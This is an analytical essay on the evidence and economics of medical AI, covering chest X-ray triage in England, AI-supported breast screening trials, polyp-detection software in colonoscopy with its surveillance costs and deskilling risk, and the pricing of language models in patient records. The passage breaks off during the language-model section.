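In June 2026, less than three months after the trial came out, the British government promised £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) supports the decision with early data showing that radiologists who use the technology analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, described this as "four fewer days of uncertainty" for someone who might have cancer.

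The comparison doesn't support that. It compares what appears to be an average over all cases with an earlier figure for the most complex ones. Suppose that before the AI was introduced, 90 of every 100 X-rays waited three days for a report and the ten most complex waited eight. The average was then 3.5 days. If it rose to four days after the launch, the service would have become slower, but the government could still have reported a fall from eight days to four. Eight days was not typical for patients like those in the trial. The national median for reporting a chest X-ray requested by a GP was two days in April 2025, and the median in LungIMPACT was 47 hours without prioritisation.

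Murray also drew a conclusion about how long patients wait for an answer from how long it takes to analyse a scan. In the trial, a shorter wait for the report did not lead to a noticeably shorter wait for the diagnosis. The department claims that more than 4 million people have had a faster diagnosis or all-clear, but this looks like a count of everyone whose scan the software analysed. A third of England's chest X-rays is about 2.3 million a year, so the software would be expected to have analysed scans from roughly 4 million people since 2024. Showing that they got their results faster would require a comparison with patients at hospitals without the software.

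Several other studies have measured waiting times before and after a hospital introduced AI. SHTG (2024), which assesses health technologies for the Scottish health service, judged the evidence on AI for suspected lung cancer to be limited in quantity and quality. It examined a Scottish service where the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, based on 68 patients with cancer. The service had also taken on a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through their appointments, and the cost rose by £3.59 per X-ray. At another trust, which also redesigned its service, the wait for a CT scan fell from 6 days to 3.6.

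| Source of the figures | Interval | Without or before | With or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's early data | Analysis of a scan | 8 days, most complex cases | 4 days, average |
| Scottish service, before and after | Time to treatment | 58 days | 51 days |
| Single trust, before and after | X-ray to CT scan | 6 days | 3.6 days |
| LungIMPACT, random days | X-ray to diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
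| Immediate reading by radiographers, random allocation, no AI | X-ray to diagnosis | 63 days | 32 days |

Like the before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts, the two in the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the software, and a hospital that copied only the software might see no improvement. LungIMPACT isolated the effect of one function of one product, and its result is reliable for that function in hospitals where CT scans are hard to get quickly. The largest improvement came from a trial without AI, in which hospital staff changed what happened after the X-ray. That trial was small, but it suggests that much of the delay occurs after the X-ray.

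AI might speed up diagnosis if CT scans became easier to get. *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) reports that England added 125 CT and MRI scanners between March 2024 and March 2026. With more free appointments, an X-ray report that arrives 13 hours sooner might lead to an earlier CT scan. That would fit the better results the evaluators found at trusts with enough CT capacity. But if waits for a diagnosis fall over the next few years, the new scanners will make it harder to tell from national figures how much the AI contributed.

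It is also unclear how much the £20 million will cover. If it all went to the 60 or so acute trusts not yet using the software, each would get about £333,000, close to the average in 2023. Split among all 124, it would give each about £161,000 for about three years. An average trust takes about 56,000 chest X-rays a year. At the £1 per scan that NICE's assessors assumed for fracture software, fees alone would use up the £161,000 in less than three years, leaving nothing for integration, training or project managers. At the Scottish service's extra cost of £3.59 per X-ray, which probably reflects its additional staff, the money would last about ten months.

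Since trusts can't all start at once, NHS England could randomise the order of the rollout, as the Saudi hospitals did with their sepsis alerts, and compare trusts that have the software with those still waiting for it. That would test AI against no AI, which LungIMPACT could not do. The trusts would need to link their X-ray and cancer records before they started, and staff would need to log their hours on the project as they work.

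## Breast screening: when AI replaces part of the reading work

Staff in English hospitals still had to read every chest X-ray after they started using the AI. AI is more likely to save money in breast screening, because many European programmes pay for two readings of every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and software might replace one of them.

In double reading, two radiologists examine the same images. If they disagree or have doubts, a consensus meeting or a third reader settles the case. The programme then recalls women whose images still look suspicious and gives them further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. In Sweden this process finds cancer in about five of every 1,000 women screened, so radiologists spend nearly all their reading time on women without cancer. Software that sorts mammograms by risk could show which ones need a second reader.

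### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds.

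A computer assigned each woman at random to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to finish their own reading before switching on the software's marks. They were also supposed to recall the roughly 1% of women with the very highest scores, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

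| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. The totals appear to count each consensus meeting as two readings, so that reduction already includes the effect of the 65 extra meetings. Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and recalled 83 more women, with only seven more false positives.

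The trial's main purpose was to check that halving the reading work did not lead to more missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI therefore passed the test, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

The reduction in workload will probably carry over to other programmes better than the increase in cancers found. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million examinations and found that reading with AI detected about as many cancers and led to about as many recalls as double reading. MASAI used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

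### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused symptoms. Doctors call finding them overdiagnosis. A woman with one of these cancers has treatment that cannot help her, and the health service pays for it.

Of the 76 additional cancers detected in MASAI, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues point out that AI did not increase the number of low-grade in situ cancers detected, the type most likely to be harmless, and that about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade. This is reassuring, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

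The published rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Most of the other 65 would presumably have turned up at a later screening or never. The next screening round should help to show which, because if AI mainly brings diagnoses forward, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

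### Routine use in Germany

Radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study could decide for themselves whether to use AI, whereas those in MASAI had to follow the trial's rules. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software came from the Berlin company Vara, some of whose staff were among the researchers. It labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist dismissed an examination that the software had classed as highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

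After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, while recalls hardly changed. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Detection of in situ cancers rose by 68%, but the 8% rise in detection of invasive cancers could have been due to chance, so overdiagnosis is a greater worry here than in MASAI.

The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations it had labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for it by giving more weight to comparable examinations, and several checks gave similar results, but a randomised trial does not depend on such corrections.

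PRAIM also provides no direct evidence of savings from replacing a reader, because two radiologists still read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that letting the software clear the examinations it labelled normal would have removed 57% of the reading work but missed 20 cancers that radiologists had found in those examinations. Nobody tried this on patients, and a programme that copied what the German sites did would pay for the software as well as both readers.

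A Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (2026), shows that AI's effect on workload depends on how it is used. When AI served as an extra reader, the workload rose by 6% and recalls by 11%. The study estimated that using AI to decide which mammograms needed two human readers could instead have cut the workload by up to 44%.

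### The older American software

American clinics had already bought mammogram-reading software on a large scale, with disappointing results. From the late 1990s, computer-aided detection marked suspicious spots on the images, and Medicare and other insurers paid extra for its use. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 centres and found that biopsies rose by about 20% at those that adopted the software, without a clear increase in cancers found. Insurers had been paying for more than a decade when *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found no improvement in accuracy.

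That history doesn't settle whether today's products work. The older programs relied largely on features engineers chose, such as specks of calcium, and left radiologists with many false marks to dismiss. Current systems learn from large collections of images with known outcomes (more than two million in Vara's case) and can rank whole examinations well enough to determine how many people should read each one. There is also a large randomised trial, although *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) notes that the evidence of increased detection from such trials comes from one country and one AI system.

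The financial difference depends on whether the software replaces a reading. One radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States, so the older software had no second reading to replace and could only add to the cost of reading. An American clinic that buys a modern system faces the same problem. In MASAI, the software removed most second readings, but radiologists still made the final decision and recalled only 39% of the women it gave the highest scores.

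### What the economic models include

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, simulated 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. They included the costs of invitations, mammograms, readings, consensus meetings, recalls, the AI licence and cancer treatment. They listed no separate cost for integration, local validation, training or monitoring.

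The main scenario follows practice at Linköping University Hospital, where two radiologists read the 30% of examinations with the highest AI scores. AI saved €20,703 in reading costs per 1,000 women, but the licence cost €20,840. Under MASAI's rule, which requires fewer second readings, screening cost €5,394 less per 1,000 women, or about €5 less per woman over her lifetime.

Lyth and colleagues nevertheless report a total saving of €59,320 in the main scenario, because earlier detection makes cancer treatment cheaper. They also report 10.8 additional QALYs. They assumed that every additional cancer found with AI would otherwise have become an interval cancer, which roughly halves the number of interval cancers. Six months later, Gommers and colleagues published MASAI's result, which showed a reduction of 12%, and even the favourable end of the margin of error was only 35%. The predicted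 saving on treatment is probably much too high. If it shrank in proportion to the interval cancers avoided, about €15,000 per 1,000 women would remain.

Hill and Roadevin (2026) included more of the hidden costs in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme*. They added £3.89 per examination for IT infrastructure, governance and staff time to a licence fee of £2.02, and also counted tests, treatment, recurrence and end-of-life care. They estimated that replacing one of the two readers with AI would save £31 over the lifetime of each woman invited and add 0.00019 QALYs, less than two hours of full health. Adding AI to two human readers would cost £73 more than standard screening. Replacing both readers would save the most, £160, but the trials described here have not tested that on patients. Hill and Roadevin assumed that AI leaves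 the rate of overdiagnosis unchanged.

Hill and Roadevin's saving depends heavily on the price of a reading, which they put at £25.11. Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo (2023) used £5.90, including overheads and training, in *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology*. At that price, Hill and Roadevin's AI costs of £5.91 per examination would cancel out the saving from replacing a reading.

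The higher price, £25.11, seems implausible for the reading alone. Hill and Roadevin give the average radiologist's salary as £113,962. At an assumed 1,700 working hours a year, £25.11 pays for about 22 minutes of a radiologist's time, while the radiologists in Lyth and colleagues' paper take about two minutes per reading. Employment costs and agency staff could explain part of the gap, but a programme that drops one reading probably won't save £25.

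### The highest affordable fee

A screening programme can work out how much it could pay for AI without spending more on screening:

**highest affordable fee per woman = (readings avoided × cost per reading − added recalls × cost per recall − fixed annual costs) ÷ women screened**

If MASAI's results held for 100,000 women a year, using AI would mean about 92,000 fewer readings and about 150 more recalls. The increase in recalls could be due to chance, but a cautious buyer should include it in the cost estimate.

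| Item | Number | Price | Basis of the price | Annual amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings avoided | 92,000 | €2.70 | Lyth and colleagues | €248,400 |
| Added recalls | 150 | €370.80 | Lyth and colleagues | −€55,620 |
| Integration, validation, training and monitoring | – | €50,000 a year | Assumed | −€50,000 |
| Left to pay for the software | | | | €142,780 |

The programme could afford €1.43 per woman for an AI licence. Linköping's licence costs €1.90, so the programme would lose €0.47 per woman, or €47,000 a year. Without the assumed €50,000 cost, it would almost exactly break even.

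The next table repeats the calculation with other prices for a reading. The British rows use Hill and Roadevin's £3.89 per woman for infrastructure, governance and staff time, and an assumed £200 per recall. All rows use MASAI's numbers of readings and recalls, although British programmes recall more women and might get different results.

| Who does the reading | Cost per reading | Highest affordable fee | Licence fee in the models |
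|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish hospital radiologists | €2.70 | €1.43 | €1.90 |
| An outside company in Sweden | €4.80 | €3.36 | €1.90 |
| British radiologists, Vargas-Palacios and colleagues | £5.90 | £1.24 | £2.02 |
| British locums (temporary staff) | £10.30 | £5.29 | £2.02 |
| British readers, Hill and Roadevin | £25.11 | £18.91 | £2.02 |

AI pays for itself where readings are expensive, such as in programmes that rely on outside companies or locums. It saves little where salaried radiologists read quickly. In PRAIM, the average reading with AI took about 50 seconds. At that speed and the Swedish hourly rate of €79, a reading would cost €1.10, and the Swedish programme in the example would lose money on AI even if the software were free.

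Accuracy can matter more than any of these prices. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues calculated that Mia, a British product that replaces the second reader, was worth using at up to £5.50 per examination. They used cost figures from its manufacturer and counted health effects as well as spending. The maximum price rose to £8.85 if specificity improved from 97.3% to 99%, because fewer healthy women would need further tests. In a scenario where Mia was a few percentage points less accurate than human readers, it was not worth using at any price.

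The fee calculation also omits treatment costs. MASAI's results imply about 142 additional cancers found per 100,000 women. Lyth and colleagues put the first year of treatment at about €12,650 for all but the most advanced cancers. If only a tenth of the 142 were overdiagnosed, treating them would cost about €180,000, more than the €142,780 left to pay for the software. Earlier treatment of the other cancers could save more than that, but we can't settle the fee without knowing how many cancers fall into each group.

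### Cash or shorter queues

At Linköping's speed of 29 readings an hour, avoiding 92,000 readings would free about 3,170 hours a year, less than two full-time jobs. Hill and Roadevin cite a 29% shortfall of consultant radiologists in the UK. A programme short of radiologists won't cut posts in response to the time saved, so its payroll stays the same.

Spending on locums is easier to cut. Suppose locums do 10% of the readings in a British programme, or 20,000 a year for 100,000 women, at £10.30 each. Dropping them would save £206,000 in cash, just enough to pay a licence fee of £2.02 per woman (£202,000). The other 72,000 avoided readings, worth about £425,000 at £5.90 each, would free salaried radiologists for other work. The programme would still have to pay £389,000 for Hill and Roadevin's other AI costs, so its budget would rise even though the value of the work saved exceeds the cost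 of the software.

Gommers told AJMC's *Change is Coming* that radiologists could use that time for other clinical work, which might reduce waiting times. If each of the 150 additional recalls took a radiologist half an hour, together they would use only 75 of the 3,170 hours. Radiologists could spend the rest in clinics for women with symptoms, if those clinics also had rooms and other staff available. Otherwise patients would keep waiting, as they did in the English chest X-ray trial.

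The hours saved may also be spread too thinly across centres to make much difference. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms* (2026) found that reading took up only 9% of the working time of Norway's breast screening radiologists in 2024, or 1,177 working days across 16 centres. A 44% reduction in reading would save each centre about 32 days a year on average, less than one day a week. A centre could use that time for an extra clinic in most weeks, but could hardly manage with one fewer radiologist.

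England is now testing AI on a much larger scale in EDITH, a £10 million trial launched in November 2026 that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that AI will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

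## Colonoscopy: finding more polyps and paying for what follows

AI can pay for itself in breast screening by replacing a reading, but colonoscopy software can't save money this way because a doctor still has to carry out the whole examination. Any saving has to come from cancers prevented years later, while the cost of dealing with what the software finds begins the same day.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a thin tube with a camera through the large bowel and checks the lining for polyps while slowly withdrawing the tube. Polyps are small growths that are mostly harmless, but some, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one. A contributor to *The AI in the room*, published by ASGBI, an association of British and Irish surgeons,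 recalls a flash of irritation when the software marked a flat growth they had just passed over.

### Why trials count adenomas

A trial would have to follow a very large number of people for about ten years to show that the software prevents cancer. Researchers therefore measure the adenoma detection rate instead, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In Poland's screening programme, patients whose doctors had a rate below 11% were about 11 times as likely to develop cancer between examinations as patients whose doctors reached 20%, according to *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic*. The margin of error ran from 1.4 to 87 times, but larger studies also link higher rates to fewer cancers.

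That link comes from comparing doctors who worked without AI. A doctor with a high detection rate probably inspects more of the bowel lining, and so finds dangerous growths as well as trivial ones. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so it will miss a cancer behind a fold that the doctor hurries past. It may still raise that doctor's detection rate by pointing out tiny adenomas in plain view. For this reason, clinical experts advising on NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) doubted that the link would hold for AI.

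### Results in trials and in everyday practice

Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. The figures below come from *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a 2025 statement by the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE). An advanced growth is one whose size or cells give it a higher risk of becoming cancer.

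| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with an advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with a polyp that can't become cancer | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Adenomas missed, in trials that examined patients twice | 35% | 16% |
| Average time spent withdrawing the camera | 9.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

With AI, doctors found adenomas in eight more patients per 100, but advanced growths in only about one more. Most of the gain therefore came from small adenomas, and an expert told NICE that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer. When NICE's assessors looked at each product separately, none significantly improved the detection of advanced adenomas or of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer and is hard to see.

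Results from ordinary practice are weaker. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting of diagnostic, screening, and surveillance colonoscopy* reports a randomised trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, where experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients when using AI and 37.7% without it. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, another randomised trial, also found no benefit. Doctors in that trial detected more adenomas without AI than the researchers had expected, which left less room for improvement. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a Taiwanese trial of 1,356 people, found that detection rose significantly only among patients who had already had a positive stool test. Tiny adenomas accounted for the increase. A 2024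 review of non-randomised studies by Patel and colleagues is titled *Lack of effectiveness of computer aided detection for colorectal neoplasia*.

Doctors in these trials always know whether the software is on, which may affect how carefully they look. A hospital whose doctors already find many adenomas will probably gain less than the eight points seen in the pooled trials.

### What an extra polyp costs

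Removing a polyp takes time and instruments. A laboratory usually examines the tissue, although English screening guidance lets doctors discard some small, benign-looking polyps without testing them. The number and type of adenomas determine when the patient has to come back. Under one simplified American rule, a patient with two small adenomas returns after ten years and a patient with three returns after three years. If the doctor sees two and the software points out a third, the patient comes back seven years sooner. Each repeat (surveillance) examination is another chance to find small adenomas and keep the patient on that schedule. As in breast screening, some of these people would never have developed cancer.

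*Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten years of screening for Europeans aged 60 to 69. Some countries offer everyone a colonoscopy, while others, including England, offer one only after a positive stool test. The table converts the results to figures per 10,000 people.

| | Colonoscopy as the first test | Colonoscopy after a stool test |
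|---|---|---|
| Cancers without AI | 82 | 582 |
| Cancers with AI | 71 | 577 |
| People under surveillance without AI | 2,645 | 5,226 |
| People under surveillance with AI | 3,282 | 5,308 |
| Extra people under surveillance per cancer avoided | 57 | 16 |

The software is cheap by comparison. NICE lists one product, ENDO-AID, at £29,916 plus £3,189 a year for maintenance after the first year. Over five years, at 1,000 examinations a year, that comes to about £8.50 per examination. Another, GI Genius, costs £1,500 a month by subscription, or £18 per examination at the same volume. In a room that does 500 examinations a year, the cost per examination would be twice as high.

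The next table shows the estimated added cost of using ENDO-AID for 10,000 people whose first test is a colonoscopy. The software price comes from NICE, and the other prices are assumptions.

| Item | Amount | Price | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10,000 examinations | £8.50 | £85,000 |
| Longer examinations | 88 hours | £300 an hour | £26,400 |
| Laboratory tests on extra adenomas | 2,200 | £40 | £88,000 |
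| Surveillance, one repeat each | 637 people | £600 | £382,200 |
| Total | | | £581,600 |

Software makes up about 15% of the total. The estimate leaves out the additional harmless polyps, and some people would need more than one repeat examination. The total works out to about £53,000 for each of the 11 cancers avoided. If avoiding a cancer saved £20,000 in treatment, the patient would have to gain about 1.7 QALYs for the software to be worth its cost at £20,000 per QALY, which somebody in their sixties could plausibly do.

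However, the estimate of 11 avoided cancers is very uncertain. Given the margin of error, Hassan and colleagues' result could be anywhere from 43 fewer cancers per 10,000 people to 21 more, while the increase in surveillance is much larger than its margin of error. A hospital would take on a fairly predictable cost for a benefit that may not exist. If it already has a waiting list for colonoscopy, the repeat examinations would also delay other patients, some of whom have symptoms.

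### Why one model found savings

An earlier American model produced a much more favourable estimate. In *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence for screening colonoscopy*, Areia, Mori and colleagues (2022) estimated that AI would save $57 per person, or $290 million a year across the United States. AI would add $77 to the cost of screening and follow-up but save $134 on cancer treatment. Six researchers, including Hassan and Mori, worked on both models, so the disagreement doesn't come from rival groups.

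| | Areia and colleagues | Hassan and colleagues, colonoscopy as first test |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain in adenoma detection | 44% | About 22% |
| Screening | Every ten years from 50 to 80 | Once, at 60 to 69 |
| Participation | 60% | 100% |
| Follow-up | To age 100 | Ten years |
| Cancers avoided per 10,000 people | 28 | 11 |
| Effect on surveillance | Falls by 7% over a lifetime | Rises by 24% over ten years |

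The estimated saving depends heavily on how much AI is assumed to improve detection. Areia and colleagues based their assumption on the six trials available at the time, but the 44 trials pooled later showed about half the improvement. If the treatment savings and the added follow-up costs were both halved while the software fees stayed at about $40 per person, the $57 saving would fall to roughly $10. Areia and colleagues also assumed that AI improved detection equally for high-risk and low-risk adenomas. When they removed the improvement for high-risk adenomas, the saving fell to $22.

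The length of follow-up explains much of the disagreement about surveillance. In the model by Areia and colleagues, surveillance examinations also rise by 14% in the first ten years, but they fall in later decades because doctors have already removed adenomas that would have grown. A ten-year model leaves out that fall and the cancers prevented after year ten, so it may be too pessimistic. But the later savings depend on how often small adenomas would turn into cancer.

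The models also differ widely in how many people have surveillance. Even without AI, about a quarter of the people in Hassan and colleagues' model have it within ten years. Areia and colleagues' model has only about four surveillance examinations per 100 people over the same period, and the differences in age and participation probably explain only part of the gap. Areia and colleagues assumed that anyone with one or two small adenomas would return to ordinary ten-year screening, which keeps the cost of finding these adenomas low. A hospital whose doctors call such patients back sooner would pay more than that model predicts.

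Neither model tests the most important assumption, that removing an adenoma found by software prevents as much cancer as removing one found by a more careful doctor. If it prevents less, the benefit shrinks in both models, but the cost of follow-up remains.

### Guidelines that disagree on the same evidence

Four bodies have reached different positions since early 2025.

| Body | Position |
|---|---|
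| BMJ guideline panel, 2025 | Weak recommendation against routine use |
| American Gastroenterological Association, 2025 | No recommendation for or against |
| ESGE, 2025 | Weak recommendation for use in screening and surveillance |
| NICE, March 2026 | Hospitals may use six products for four years while companies gather evidence |

The BMJ guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, relied on the pooled trials and on Hassan and colleagues' model. ESGE used the same evidence and voted 13 to 6 in favour. The majority thought that most patients who had already decided to have a colonoscopy would accept more repeat examinations for a small chance of avoiding cancer. The model's prediction of no increase in bleeding or perforation also supports their view. The minority thought the benefit too small to justify the overdiagnosis and surveillance.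 The two sides disagreed about what patients would want, but neither panel had found any studies of patients' preferences. The panels did not consider cost as an outcome, so a recommendation in favour doesn't mean the software is worth a hospital buying.

The American association's position appears in Sultan (2025), *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*. According to passages quoted by Healio (2025), most polyps found in colonoscopies are tiny and unlikely to become dangerous, and more detection puts more people under intensive surveillance. "Right now, AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions," Shahnaz Sultan said in a statement reported by Patient Care Online (2025). She wants the software to find difficult lesions before she recommends it to everybody.

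The case for using AI is stronger for doctors who find few adenomas. According to *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a second American model, by Thiruvengadam and colleagues (2023), projected 79 fewer cancers per 10,000 people over a lifetime if AI improved every doctor's detection rate, and 67 fewer if it helped only doctors with rates below 25%. On those figures, a hospital could get about 85% of the benefit by giving the software only to those doctors. But NICE's assessors found mixed evidence on whether less experienced doctors gain more from it.

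NICE's economic analysis favoured every product it could model, but estimated only about a 50% chance that each was cost-effective. The chance may be lower, because the committee thought some costs were missing, including repeat examinations for people with several small polyps. None of the 44 pooled trials measured cancer rates. A study of one product was still collecting this data in March 2026, so the software's main benefit remained unproven.

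### Polish doctors after three months with AI

Even if the software helps while it is on, doctors may get worse at finding adenomas without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

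| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction of AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and paid less attention when it was off. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

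Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study, on 1 January 2022. This freed appointments for people on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. Busier doctors may also have withdrawn the camera faster, but the study has no data on withdrawal times. No comparison centres went without AI over the same months, so the researchers couldn't separate these effects from a loss of skill.

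Two results make other explanations, such as a change in patients, more plausible. First, detection with AI on was lower than it had been before the software arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. If doctors had only become dependent on the software, switching it on should have made up for much of the loss. Second, the decline was very fast. The study includes an average of only 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. In a reply to letters about the study, they described it as a way of generating hypotheses.

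A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their performance without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Doctors who already found many adenomas improved. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the software. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors in the study found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial polyps. That is possible, but the patients were not randomised, and the pooled trials found advanced growths slightly more often with AI.

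### A cost outside the purchase plan

If the loss of skill is real, it will affect care when the software is off, for example because it has failed or the contract has ended. At the rates in the Polish study, doctors would miss adenomas in 600 more patients for every 10,000 they examined without AI. The hospital would get no bill for these misses, and the cancers might appear years later at another hospital. The risk also makes it harder to stop paying for the software. NICE may withdraw its support after four years and tells hospitals to consider this when they negotiate contracts, yet its price for one product, CADDIE, is based on a five-year contract.

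Loss of skill would also inflate the estimated benefit of AI. In the Polish study, detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than on days when the same doctors worked without it, but 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit in the same way, because doctors in the group without AI had often been using it on other patients.

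van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, propose regular practice with the software off and separate checks of doctors' results with and without it. Both would add to the operating cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need roughly 800 examinations without AI before the purchase and another 800 afterwards. A doctor who did 200 a year would need four years to provide the first 800, so a hospital would have to pool its doctors' results and could easily overlook a decline in one of them. If the software does help, patients examined on the days without it would also lose that benefit.

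## Language models in the patient record: usage fees, local servers and clinicians' checking time

Hospitals now connect language models to patients' records, so a doctor can ask for a summary of someone's cancer treatment instead of searching through years of notes. These models are harder to budget for than polyp-detection software, whose cost a hospital can forecast from the number of colonoscopies it does each year, because suppliers often charge for the amount of text a model reads and writes. Each question usually costs little, but the time clinicians spend checking the answers can cost far more.

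### What hospitals pay for

Natarajan and colleagues write that a hospital can pay for a language model by use, pay a fixed fee for a subscription or licence, or run a model on its own computers and pay for the machines, electricity and staff. Many hospitals will probably mix these. Microsoft, for example, sells its note-writing tool, Dragon Copilot, by subscription, by use, or by a combination in which hospitals pay extra for heavy users. As part of the exchange, some hospitals also let the supplier use patients' records to develop and sell new models, which doesn't appear on any bill.

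Suppliers that charge by use often charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In a simulation that Natarajan and colleagues cite, a clinical note came to 450 tokens and a question about it to 10. There is no standard token, because each supplier decides how its software splits up text. The same text took 1.57 times as many tokens in Spanish as in English with one of OpenAI's methods, and 1.33 times as many with another. At the same price per token, notes that cost $10,000 to process in English would cost $15,700 in Spanish with the first method and $13,300 with the second.

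Usage fees can be hard to estimate even when a hospital pays by the session. Dragon Copilot costs $0.25 per session for customers who pay by use. An outpatient visit counts as one session, but a hospital stay may count as several. A hospital with 20,000 stays a year would pay $5,000 if each stay counted as one session and $25,000 if each counted as five.

The bill also depends on how staff set up a task. The researchers who ran the simulation cut the cost to as little as one-seventeenth by putting 50 questions about a note into one request. With 50 separate requests, the model processes the same note 50 times, which takes 23,000 tokens including the questions, compared with 950 for a single request. The cost falls less steeply than the token count, presumably because the model generates 50 answers either way. To get this saving, a hospital needs someone who can redesign the requests and check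 that the answers are still right.

### Stanford's assistant and its claimed savings

Stanford's ChatEHR gives clinicians a chat window inside the patient's record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe its first three months in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. Of these, 1,075 completed the training and used it in 23,000 sessions. The average question cost $0.16, and the model fees came to about $1,500 a month.

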